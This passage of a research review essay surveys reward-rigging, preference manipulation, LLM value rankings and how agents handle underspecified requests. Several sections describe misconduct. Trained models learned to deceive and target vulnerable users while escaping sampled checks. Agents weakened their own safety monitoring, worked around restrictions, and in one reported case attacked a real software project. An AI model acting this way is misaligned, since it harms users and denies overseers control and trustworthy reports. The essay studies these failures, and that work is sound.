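is the same for every policy π the agent could follow. Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and E[R | h] is the average reward function it would hold after that history. The condition must hold from every point the agent could reach, not only at the start.

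An uninfluenceable process always passes this test, but some processes that pass it can still be manipulated. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. The agent normally gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to get the point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the average doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing.

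Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet a future banker and a future doctor would both have been better off without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never behaves this way, and that with any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would produce this behaviour.

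They tested these ideas on a small grid, where a simulated agent could walk to either parent, to money (for a banker) or to a stethoscope (for a doctor). They treated the mother's opinion as correct, and each step lowered the agent's score by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money. It gave itself a score of 4.9 because it still considered both careers equally likely to be right, but by the mother's standard it scored −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her, because only hearing her answer could change its reward function. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, it asked the father because he was closer.

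Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing what the agent is trying to learn. If they tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximise what people *would have written* if they had never turned it on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. On the grid, an agent built this way aimed for what the mother would have said and behaved sensibly in every case. But designers would have to define in advance what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, which gives the agent a motive to tamper with it.

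In theory, an assistance game avoids rigging because the person's preferences are set at random at the start and then stay fixed, so the assistant can gain nothing by misleading itself about them. But real preferences change, and an assistant can help change them.

### Making people easier to please

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing people's worries about their health pleases them more than urging them to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

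Even if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted at every moment, it could still score higher by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each exposure at +100. The total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

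They prove a more general result for simple cases in which a change in someone's preferences is permanent. If the changed person would give the AI a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the person's preferences.

Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimises only for the next click will recommend clickbait, even though users come to distrust it. One that plans further ahead may account for the loss of trust and stop. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to whose judgement the AI should follow, and find a serious problem with each.

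| The AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | It gains by changing them, as with Bob |
| What they want at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| What they wanted at the start | It can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| What they would have wanted without the AI | It can't help them improve on that, and may still push them away from it |
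| What they want at each moment, as long as it never alters how their wants develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| What they want from the next step only | It is less capable, and may still resort to clickbait |
| One set of preferences that its designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

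Giving someone what they originally wanted can even turn them against it. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which wishes should count.

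Experiments show that language models can learn to manipulate the users whose feedback trains them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. However, the users were simulated, and the training rewarded good ratings rather than lasting changes in what users wanted.

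People's preferences can change quickly even when nobody is trying to change them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 944 people described a recent emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation. The researchers first asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot or a human stranger, then assigned them one or the other at random. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, and their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

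The chatbots were instructed only to be supportive; they weren't asked to win anyone over. Many participants found them more supportive than expected, so part of the shift may have come from people discovering something they liked, which is usually a good reason to change one's mind. But a system that earned more when people returned would profit from the shift whether or not it was good for them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually builds its own objectives into what its users want and then appears to be serving their wishes.

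*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences over a given period. To apply these limits, developers need a baseline for comparison. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be how much a human tutor would have changed the student. For Alice's assistant, it might be how her tastes would have developed without the assistant, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial like the one by Shi and colleagues can estimate the average shift across many users, but not how much Alice's assistant changed her tastes.

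## What do language models already assume about human values and worth?

A language model has a detailed picture of what people value before anyone uses it. If Alice asks one to find her a hotel for a funeral, it will probably suggest somewhere quiet near the church, although she hasn't mentioned noise. It learned from other people what mourners tend to want, and it applies that to her. The picture is a prior, and how well it fits Alice depends on how much she resembles the people the model learned from.

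### Where the picture comes from

Most of what language models assume about human values comes from text. A model in training predicts the next word of a complaint or an advice column better if it can work out what the writer wanted, so it learns a great deal about what people want. It learns more from training on raters' choices between answers. Many developers also write down principles, such as honesty or respect for a user's choices, and reward answers that fit them.

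The people who supply this material are not a fair sample of humanity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Delphi, a model that researchers trained directly on 1.75 million moral judgements. Most of the judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 openly available models across six languages. Switching language often changed a model's verdict but rarely brought it closer to the values of the people who speak that language. The models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when those judgements were originally Chinese. Utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages.

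Later training can change a model's stated values with fairly little data. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 10,000 choices between outcomes so that it would answer as an assembly of US citizens might. A larger model simulated the assembly, playing six citizens for each question based on census profiles. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Because no real citizens took part, the small model learned the larger model's assumptions about Americans.

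### How well do models predict people?

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models' preferences in these dilemmas are close to the human average but much stronger. Where people only lean towards one choice, a model may make that choice almost every time.

An assistant that is overconfident about what people prefer would ask too few questions. Suppose 70 per cent of guests like Alice prefer a quiet room to a view, and a guest loses 10 units of value by getting the wrong room. An assistant that knows the true figure expects asking to prevent an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units per guest. An assistant that treats the 70 per cent as a near-certainty expects to gain almost nothing by asking, so it books a quiet room for everyone, which is the wrong room for three guests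 in ten.

Models do much worse at predicting what a particular person will say. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models' predictions of individual answers to two surveys with those of a simple lookup that used only people's demographic details. On the US General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model tied with it, and the worst was right 49.6 per cent of the time. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, all four models were between 13.9 and 21.8 percentage points worse than the lookup when they had to give a single answer.

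The most accurate predictor on the American survey, an ordinary statistical model, still got 38 per cent of answers wrong. People with similar backgrounds disagree a lot, so an assistant that knows what people like Alice usually want still has plenty to learn from her.

Studies that compare countries have mixed results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions often track national moral opinion better. Their errors were largest on topics such as political violence and wife-beating. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no clear benefit from size, though some of the models it tested were as old as GPT-2. The models understated how much countries disagree and rated most topics as more acceptable than real respondents did, in line with liberal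 Western opinion.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models simulate some countries' values better than others. The main pattern also appeared in a second international survey with different topics, so it isn't specific to one questionnaire.

On this evidence, language models' assumptions about what people value are least accurate for people who use languages other than English and people in countries with stricter moral views than the liberal West. They are also inaccurate for anyone who disagrees with most people of their own background.

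A good score on a survey may also overstate how well a model would do in practice, because real choices seldom come as two fixed options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people and models moral dilemmas with two options, then with four. The extra options changed which values each group favoured, but not equally. In dilemmas about advising someone, the models moved away from freedom much more than people did.

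### Did the hard part turn out to be easy?

In 2023, Barnett began a dispute about how much credit models deserve for this knowledge. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he claimed that GPT-4 had made human values look easier to specify. His claim depends on the difference between an AI that understands human values and one that people can consult about them. An AI that merely understands them might lie about what it knows, or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when asked, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person.

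Barnett's evidence that MIRI's researchers had expected more difficulty comes mostly from their own examples. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Yudkowsky writes that a safe wish would have to include every judgement the person would make about the result. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room after being told to fill a cauldron, and called the scene "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett expected that no near-future AI would fail that badly on such a task.

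The reply, as with Bensinger's genie, is that understanding human values was never the hard part. Barnett quotes Soares, who says most of the difficulty is in directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all. Barnett does not dispute that this remains hard, and says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Barnett seems largely right on the narrower claim about specifying values, since models fill the cauldron and stop. But "about as good as an average person" is a modest standard for a system that acts for someone in particular, because an average person would often guess wrongly about Alice too. It may also be too low for a very powerful system. An AI that searched for whichever outcome a model rated highest would tend to find strange cases, unlike anything people have written about, where the model's ratings are least trustworthy. MIRI's writers raised a version of this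 worry before language models existed.

### Trading one life against another

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have their own ranking of outcomes, which is different from knowing what people value. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with only A or B allowed as an answer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question many times, with the outcomes in both orders, because a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

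They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Their formula is close to the noisy-choice model, except that each outcome's score varies around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much the score varies, and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the scores predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences fit a single ranking. The fit was better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In a later version of the paper, the scores predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers.

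To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each group of people:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Mazeika and colleagues calculate an exchange rate between two groups of people, which is the ratio of numbers at which saving either group gets the same score from a model. For GPT-4o, saving one Japanese life scored about the same as saving ten American lives, and saving one atheist about the same as saving ten Christians. The model's own well-being scored above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI agents scored above that of some people. The researchers write that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

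Larger models also had more similar rankings. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text, but did not test this.

The formula can turn a small difference in scores into a large ratio. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 to 1 when a is 1, but 7.4 to 1 when a is 0.25. A model that barely distinguishes saving 100 people from saving 200 has a small a, so its slight preferences between groups will produce large exchange rates.

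### What changes with the wording

In the original question, the model chose between "600 Christians are saved" and "500 Muslims are saved" without being told what would happen to the group it didn't choose. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader reran the experiment with the released code and had the model choose between saving the Christians while the Muslims died and the reverse.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
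|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The reader suspected that the model had taken the original question to be about which piece of news it would rather hear. The reader also found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The finding that GPT-4o values itself above an ordinary American may therefore depend partly on whom it took "you" to mean.

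Mazeika replied that the question was meant to compare pieces of news against an assumed background, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. The team had already tested whether American lives scored low because the model assumed sick Americans would probably recover anyway. Adding the words "who would otherwise die" barely changed the ratios. But if the question compares pieces of news, a low score for American lives doesn't show that the model thinks an American is worth less than someone else.

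Mazeika and colleagues had also tested rephrasings, typing errors and seven languages, and found that GPT-4o's scores correlated strongly across all of them. This is compatible with the reader's result, because a correlation stays high if every gap shrinks in proportion, and the order of the groups did not change in the reader's test. So the order looks fairly stable, even though the size of the ratios does not.

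Even the order can depend on the words used to describe a group. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger's replication, ran the experiment on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of the immigration groups and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, though the two phrases describe the same people. The scores seem to depend on a phrase's tone at least as much as on the people it refers to.

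Models from different companies shared some preferences. Most put a much lower value on saving white people from terminal illness than on saving people of any other race. GPT-5 valued saving a white person about a twentieth as much, though it treated all the other racial groups almost equally. Most models also preferred saving women to saving men. Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing all races and both sexes equally. The models shared no pattern in how they ranked nationalities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued its most favoured nationality only a third more than its least favoured.

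The result also depended on which outcome the question used. When Arctotherium asked Gemini about years of healthy life, the model's answers valued white people about half as much as others, a far smaller gap than for terminal illness. When the question was about deaths, the answers ranked white people above Middle Eastern people, although many of those answers were unusable.

Less charged preferences vary in the same way. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between items such as names, numbers and cities, and found that a preference could appear or disappear depending on the prompt.

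### Do the rankings hold together?

A ranking that fits one set of choices may not fit new ones. To test this, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements. A model should prefer a better version of an outcome to a given statement at least as often as it prefers a worse version.

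When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. But the rate at which they chose each version over the unrelated statements rose through all seven versions without a dip in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and the trend was usually upwards. Still, the models often contradicted an ordering that they accepted in direct comparisons.

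Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 per cent. Coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree, and highest on questions about life and species. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in what people have written.

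### Answers given without thinking

In the original experiment and the blogger's replication, models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the exchange rates reflect snap judgements. Mazeika said in the online discussion that letting models reason first brought the rates much closer to one to one. The blogger could not check this on newer models because reasoning would have made each run about 100 times more expensive.

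Thinking before answering does not reliably make a model's rankings more coherent, though. In Ajavi and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent but lowered that of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7. Gains tended to be smallest on the subjects where models were least coherent. On religion, for example, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 7 to 10 per cent.

It is also unclear how much these valuations affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven newer models ranked outcomes consistently, with rankings that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other documents for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

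Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since judges preferred the work produced after a direct appeal to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes sometimes affected quality. But a model that picks one nationality over another in a forced choice doesn't necessarily work harder to save the people it picked.

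Advice may be different, since Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' donation recommendations did follow their measured preferences. If Alice asks which of two relief funds should get her £100, a quick answer could reflect a ranking of nationalities that the model would deny having. She would see only a charity's name and have no reason to ask how the model chose it.

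## Do current AI systems ask, or do they assume?

When Alice asks a model which relief fund should get her £100, she doesn't say whom she most wants to help. Her request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information needed to work out what she wants. The model could ask her, state an assumption and carry on, or make an assumption without telling her. Researchers have studied how models handle such requests, mostly by giving them incomplete or ambiguous ones and observing how they respond.

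### Noticing a gap but not asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But the models nearly always answered when they were simply given the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

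The models were worse at recognising ambiguity than these figures suggest, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would have recognised all the ambiguous ones. Asking also isn't always the best response. A reply that named all three actresses would save the user a step, but the test would count it as a direct answer.

Su and Cardie suspect the cause is training that rewards replies people rate as helpful, which could teach a model not to express uncertainty. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits how developers train reward models on raters' choices.

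The newest of the ten models was GPT-4.1, from 2025. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested more recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. It describes a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

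The experiment used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which a person had told a robot only some of their goals. The models saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow and had to work out the remaining goals. None of them asked a question. Qwen3.5, generally the best of the models, found 44 to 75 per cent of the hidden goals with the better of two prompts, depending on the type of puzzle. It got the complete set right in only 15 to 56 per cent of cases.

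This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to name the person's goals, and a model that asked a question instead would not have followed that instruction. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models ask questions first, and another model answered for the person. This greatly improved the results for some types of puzzle.

### Well-sourced reports on the wrong question

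Deep research agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations, so a wrong assumption at the start can waste a lot of work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents, and picked out 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote their first query after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final query included something missing from the first. Forty-five per cent of these first queries lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked a technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

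The team then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing sets of test questions. They gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and a version of GPT-5.4 with search tools, and sorted the responses to the incomplete queries into three groups:

- Ask: the agent put a question to the user instead of answering.
- Assume: the agent recognised the gap, stated an assumption and went ahead.
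- Unaware: the agent answered as if nothing were missing.

The most common response for every agent was "unaware", meaning that it did not notice the query was missing information. When an agent did notice a gap, it usually stated an assumption instead of asking. The researchers had not told the agents that queries might be incomplete, but people seldom mention that they have left something out.

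The reports on incomplete queries covered less of what the full queries asked for, but their citations were about as accurate as those in the reports on full queries. Checking the sources would therefore not show a reader if a report had answered a broader question than the one they had in mind.

To see how the agents filled the gaps, Wen and colleagues traced the words in each search to the user's query, earlier searches or documents the agent had already found. When a query lacked details, fewer of the search words came from the user and more came from none of these sources, probably because the agents were drawing on what they had learned in training. For these queries, the agents also jumped between topics more often and narrowed their searches less.

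In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Agents may notice only the worst gaps, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions lowers quality. A stated assumption also lets the reader see what went wrong, a benefit the quality scores didn't measure.

### Agents that should have stopped

An agent that can cancel flights and delete files can do more damage by guessing than one that writes reports. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second is the same task with one change that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. The agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and either refuses or asks on the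 second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act can be expected to pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 per cent. The average was 45.7 per cent. Models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1 per cent of the ones they should have stopped. Only Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at going ahead. GPT-5.5 passed 60.5 per cent of pairs when the faulty version lacked a detail, but only 33.3 per cent when that version was ambiguous about what to do.

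In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, so the user ended up with no flight. In some tasks, a warning sign appeared only after the agent had begun work. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the sign from one of its tools and carried on anyway.

The models were no more careful when a mistake would be hard to undo, which is when asking first matters most. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only involved looking things up.

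More capable models weren't always better at holding back, either. Later Claude and Gemini models improved on their predecessors by 13 and 22 percentage points, while later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. Differences in training may explain this, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any cause. They also scored refusals and questions the same way, so their results don't show how often the models would have asked the user what to do.

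### When the agent has someone to ask

A model may ask more if it has an easy way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests for long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew what was missing. They made 285 incomplete versions and ran agents on each one to see whether the missing detail mattered. Without it, agents failed every time in 121 versions, had mixed results in 94, and reliably worked it out for themselves in 70.

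Some models asked a lot when the tool was available. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tasks using many software tools | Office tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

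The user's answers often helped. On the tool-using tasks, Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent of the incomplete versions when it could not ask the user and 78 per cent when it could, compared with all of the originals. On software repairs, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about repairs and did no better when it could, but it already completed 79 per cent of them, perhaps because it found many of the missing details in the code.

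GPT-5.2 asked the most and usually gained the most, but it also asked many unnecessary questions. Using a model as a judge, Pu and colleagues found excessive questioning in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. The Gemini models more often asked too few questions.

How much a model asks also depends on what it is told about the user's time. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Having someone to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. With the executive, it asked less than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, which is consistent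 with dropping the less useful questions first.

Sonnet 4.5 asked in some cases and assumed in others, depending on the task and on one sentence about the user, so it is hard to treat either as a fixed trait of a model. The agents may also have taken the tool as a sign that somebody expected questions.

### Asking too much

A model can also ask too many questions or ask them at the wrong time. Grand, Pepe and colleagues studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), using a cooperative version of Battleship. One player has up to 40 shots to sink the ships hidden on a grid and may ask up to 15 questions. A partner who can see the whole board answers yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games, and three models then played on the same boards.

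People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, asked between 14 and 15. Llama tended to use up its allowance of questions before it had learned much from shooting. The player could already have worked out the answers to about 15 per cent of GPT-4o's questions and 19 per cent of Llama's.

The researchers measured how much a player could expect to learn from each question with this formula:

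Expected information = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) · p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the probability that the partner answers incorrectly. The function H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits, and peaks at 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. If the partner errs 10 per cent of the time, a question is worth 0.53 bits when yes and no are equally likely, 0.21 bits when the player is 90 per cent sure of the answer, and nothing when the player is certain.

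Grand and colleagues first helped the weaker models by having them propose several questions and picking the most informative. This almost eliminated redundant questions but hardly improved play, apparently because the models couldn't use the answers to choose better shots.

The researchers then added a program that chose the shots and decided when to ask. It compared the best shot available now with the best shot it could expect after an answer, and slightly discounted the later one. If the best current shot had a 40 per cent chance of a hit, the program asked only if the answer would raise that chance above about 42 per cent on average. With this help, Llama's win rate against people in matched games rose from 8 per cent to 82 per cent. It also beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent of games, at about a hundredth of the cost.

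Asking well therefore involves at least three abilities: thinking of a useful question, judging whether it is worth asking now, and using the answer. A high asking rate doesn't show that a model has any of them.

### People make assumptions too

People leave many ambiguities alone, so it would be unfair to blame a model for every question it doesn't ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined about 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. The instructions included 16 phrases that could have referred to more than one object or place, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks with red at both ends. The builders did not ask directly about any of these phrases. They usually built something and then asked "like that?"

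This is often sensible. A builder can remove a misplaced block in a moment, just as Alice could cancel a hotel booking that came with free cancellation. Many other ambiguous phrases in the conversations made no difference. If someone says "that's perfect", the builder can go on without knowing exactly what "that" refers to.

The builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour of the blocks or which way a row should run. The models did roughly the opposite, asking more than people about ambiguous phrases and less about missing task details. Llama 3.3, for instance, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases. Models that reasoned before replying tended to ask more questions, although in other research models asked fewer with more reasoning effort.

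The comparison is flawed because the prompt required models in the builder's role to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, while the human builders had no such requirement. Madge and colleagues counted the relevant questions but did not measure whether asking them would have led to better buildings. Still, their study shows why a fair test has to separate gaps in instructions that matter from those people would safely ignore, as LHAW did by running each task several times.

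### What happens in real coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, its questions also increased faster than interruptions by users.

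Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons why it had stopped. The most common were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

More than half of these stops were about what the user wanted or would allow. The research agents, by contrast, rarely asked anything.

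Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32 per cent). Some of those interruptions probably came when Claude should have asked a question and didn't, though the study doesn't include a count.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning work before starting it, may affect how often it asks. The data covers one company's product, almost entirely in software engineering, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check its classifications.

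The study also found that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code needs a person's approval for each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, which gives the agent more control over when to ask.

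### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models that cover asking users questions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when told to "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". In a later explanation of these rules, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

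In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists stating assumptions and asking questions among the guidelines, which were the weakest kind of rule in an earlier version of the Model Spec. OpenAI said that users and developers can override most guidelines. A company could therefore tell an agent never to interrupt its customers, and the agent would be following the rules if it guessed instead of asking.

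Anthropic's rules are similar. Its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same.

Neither company tells its models to ask about everything, and value-of-information theory supports that choice. But phrases like "as appropriate" leave the model to judge whether its assumptions are safe. The agents that didn't notice what was missing from their research queries would not have asked under either company's rules.

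Developers' written rules are also a poor guide to which company's models ask more, so an observer has to measure how a model behaves. OpenAI expects its agents to fill in details, yet GPT-5.2 asked far more often in LHAW than the two Claude models did.

### The incidents of autumn 2026

In October 2026, several organisations disclosed cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what anyone wanted. OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude acting on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,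 reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that an Anthropic model had acted against a real software project and its maintainer during one of the institute's tests.

The institute replayed its scenario to find out what would have changed the model's behaviour. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less.

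OpenAI's cases look like failures to ask. An agent that was unsure whether an instruction covered the monitoring could have checked with someone first. The institute's finding is more troubling because the model could identify the action as harmful, so a better understanding of what people value would not have been enough to stop it. At least in that situation, the model knew what people value but didn't act on it. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it, but with far less at stake.

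Disclosures like these can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody reports the occasions when an agent stopped and asked.

### Why the tests and the field data differ

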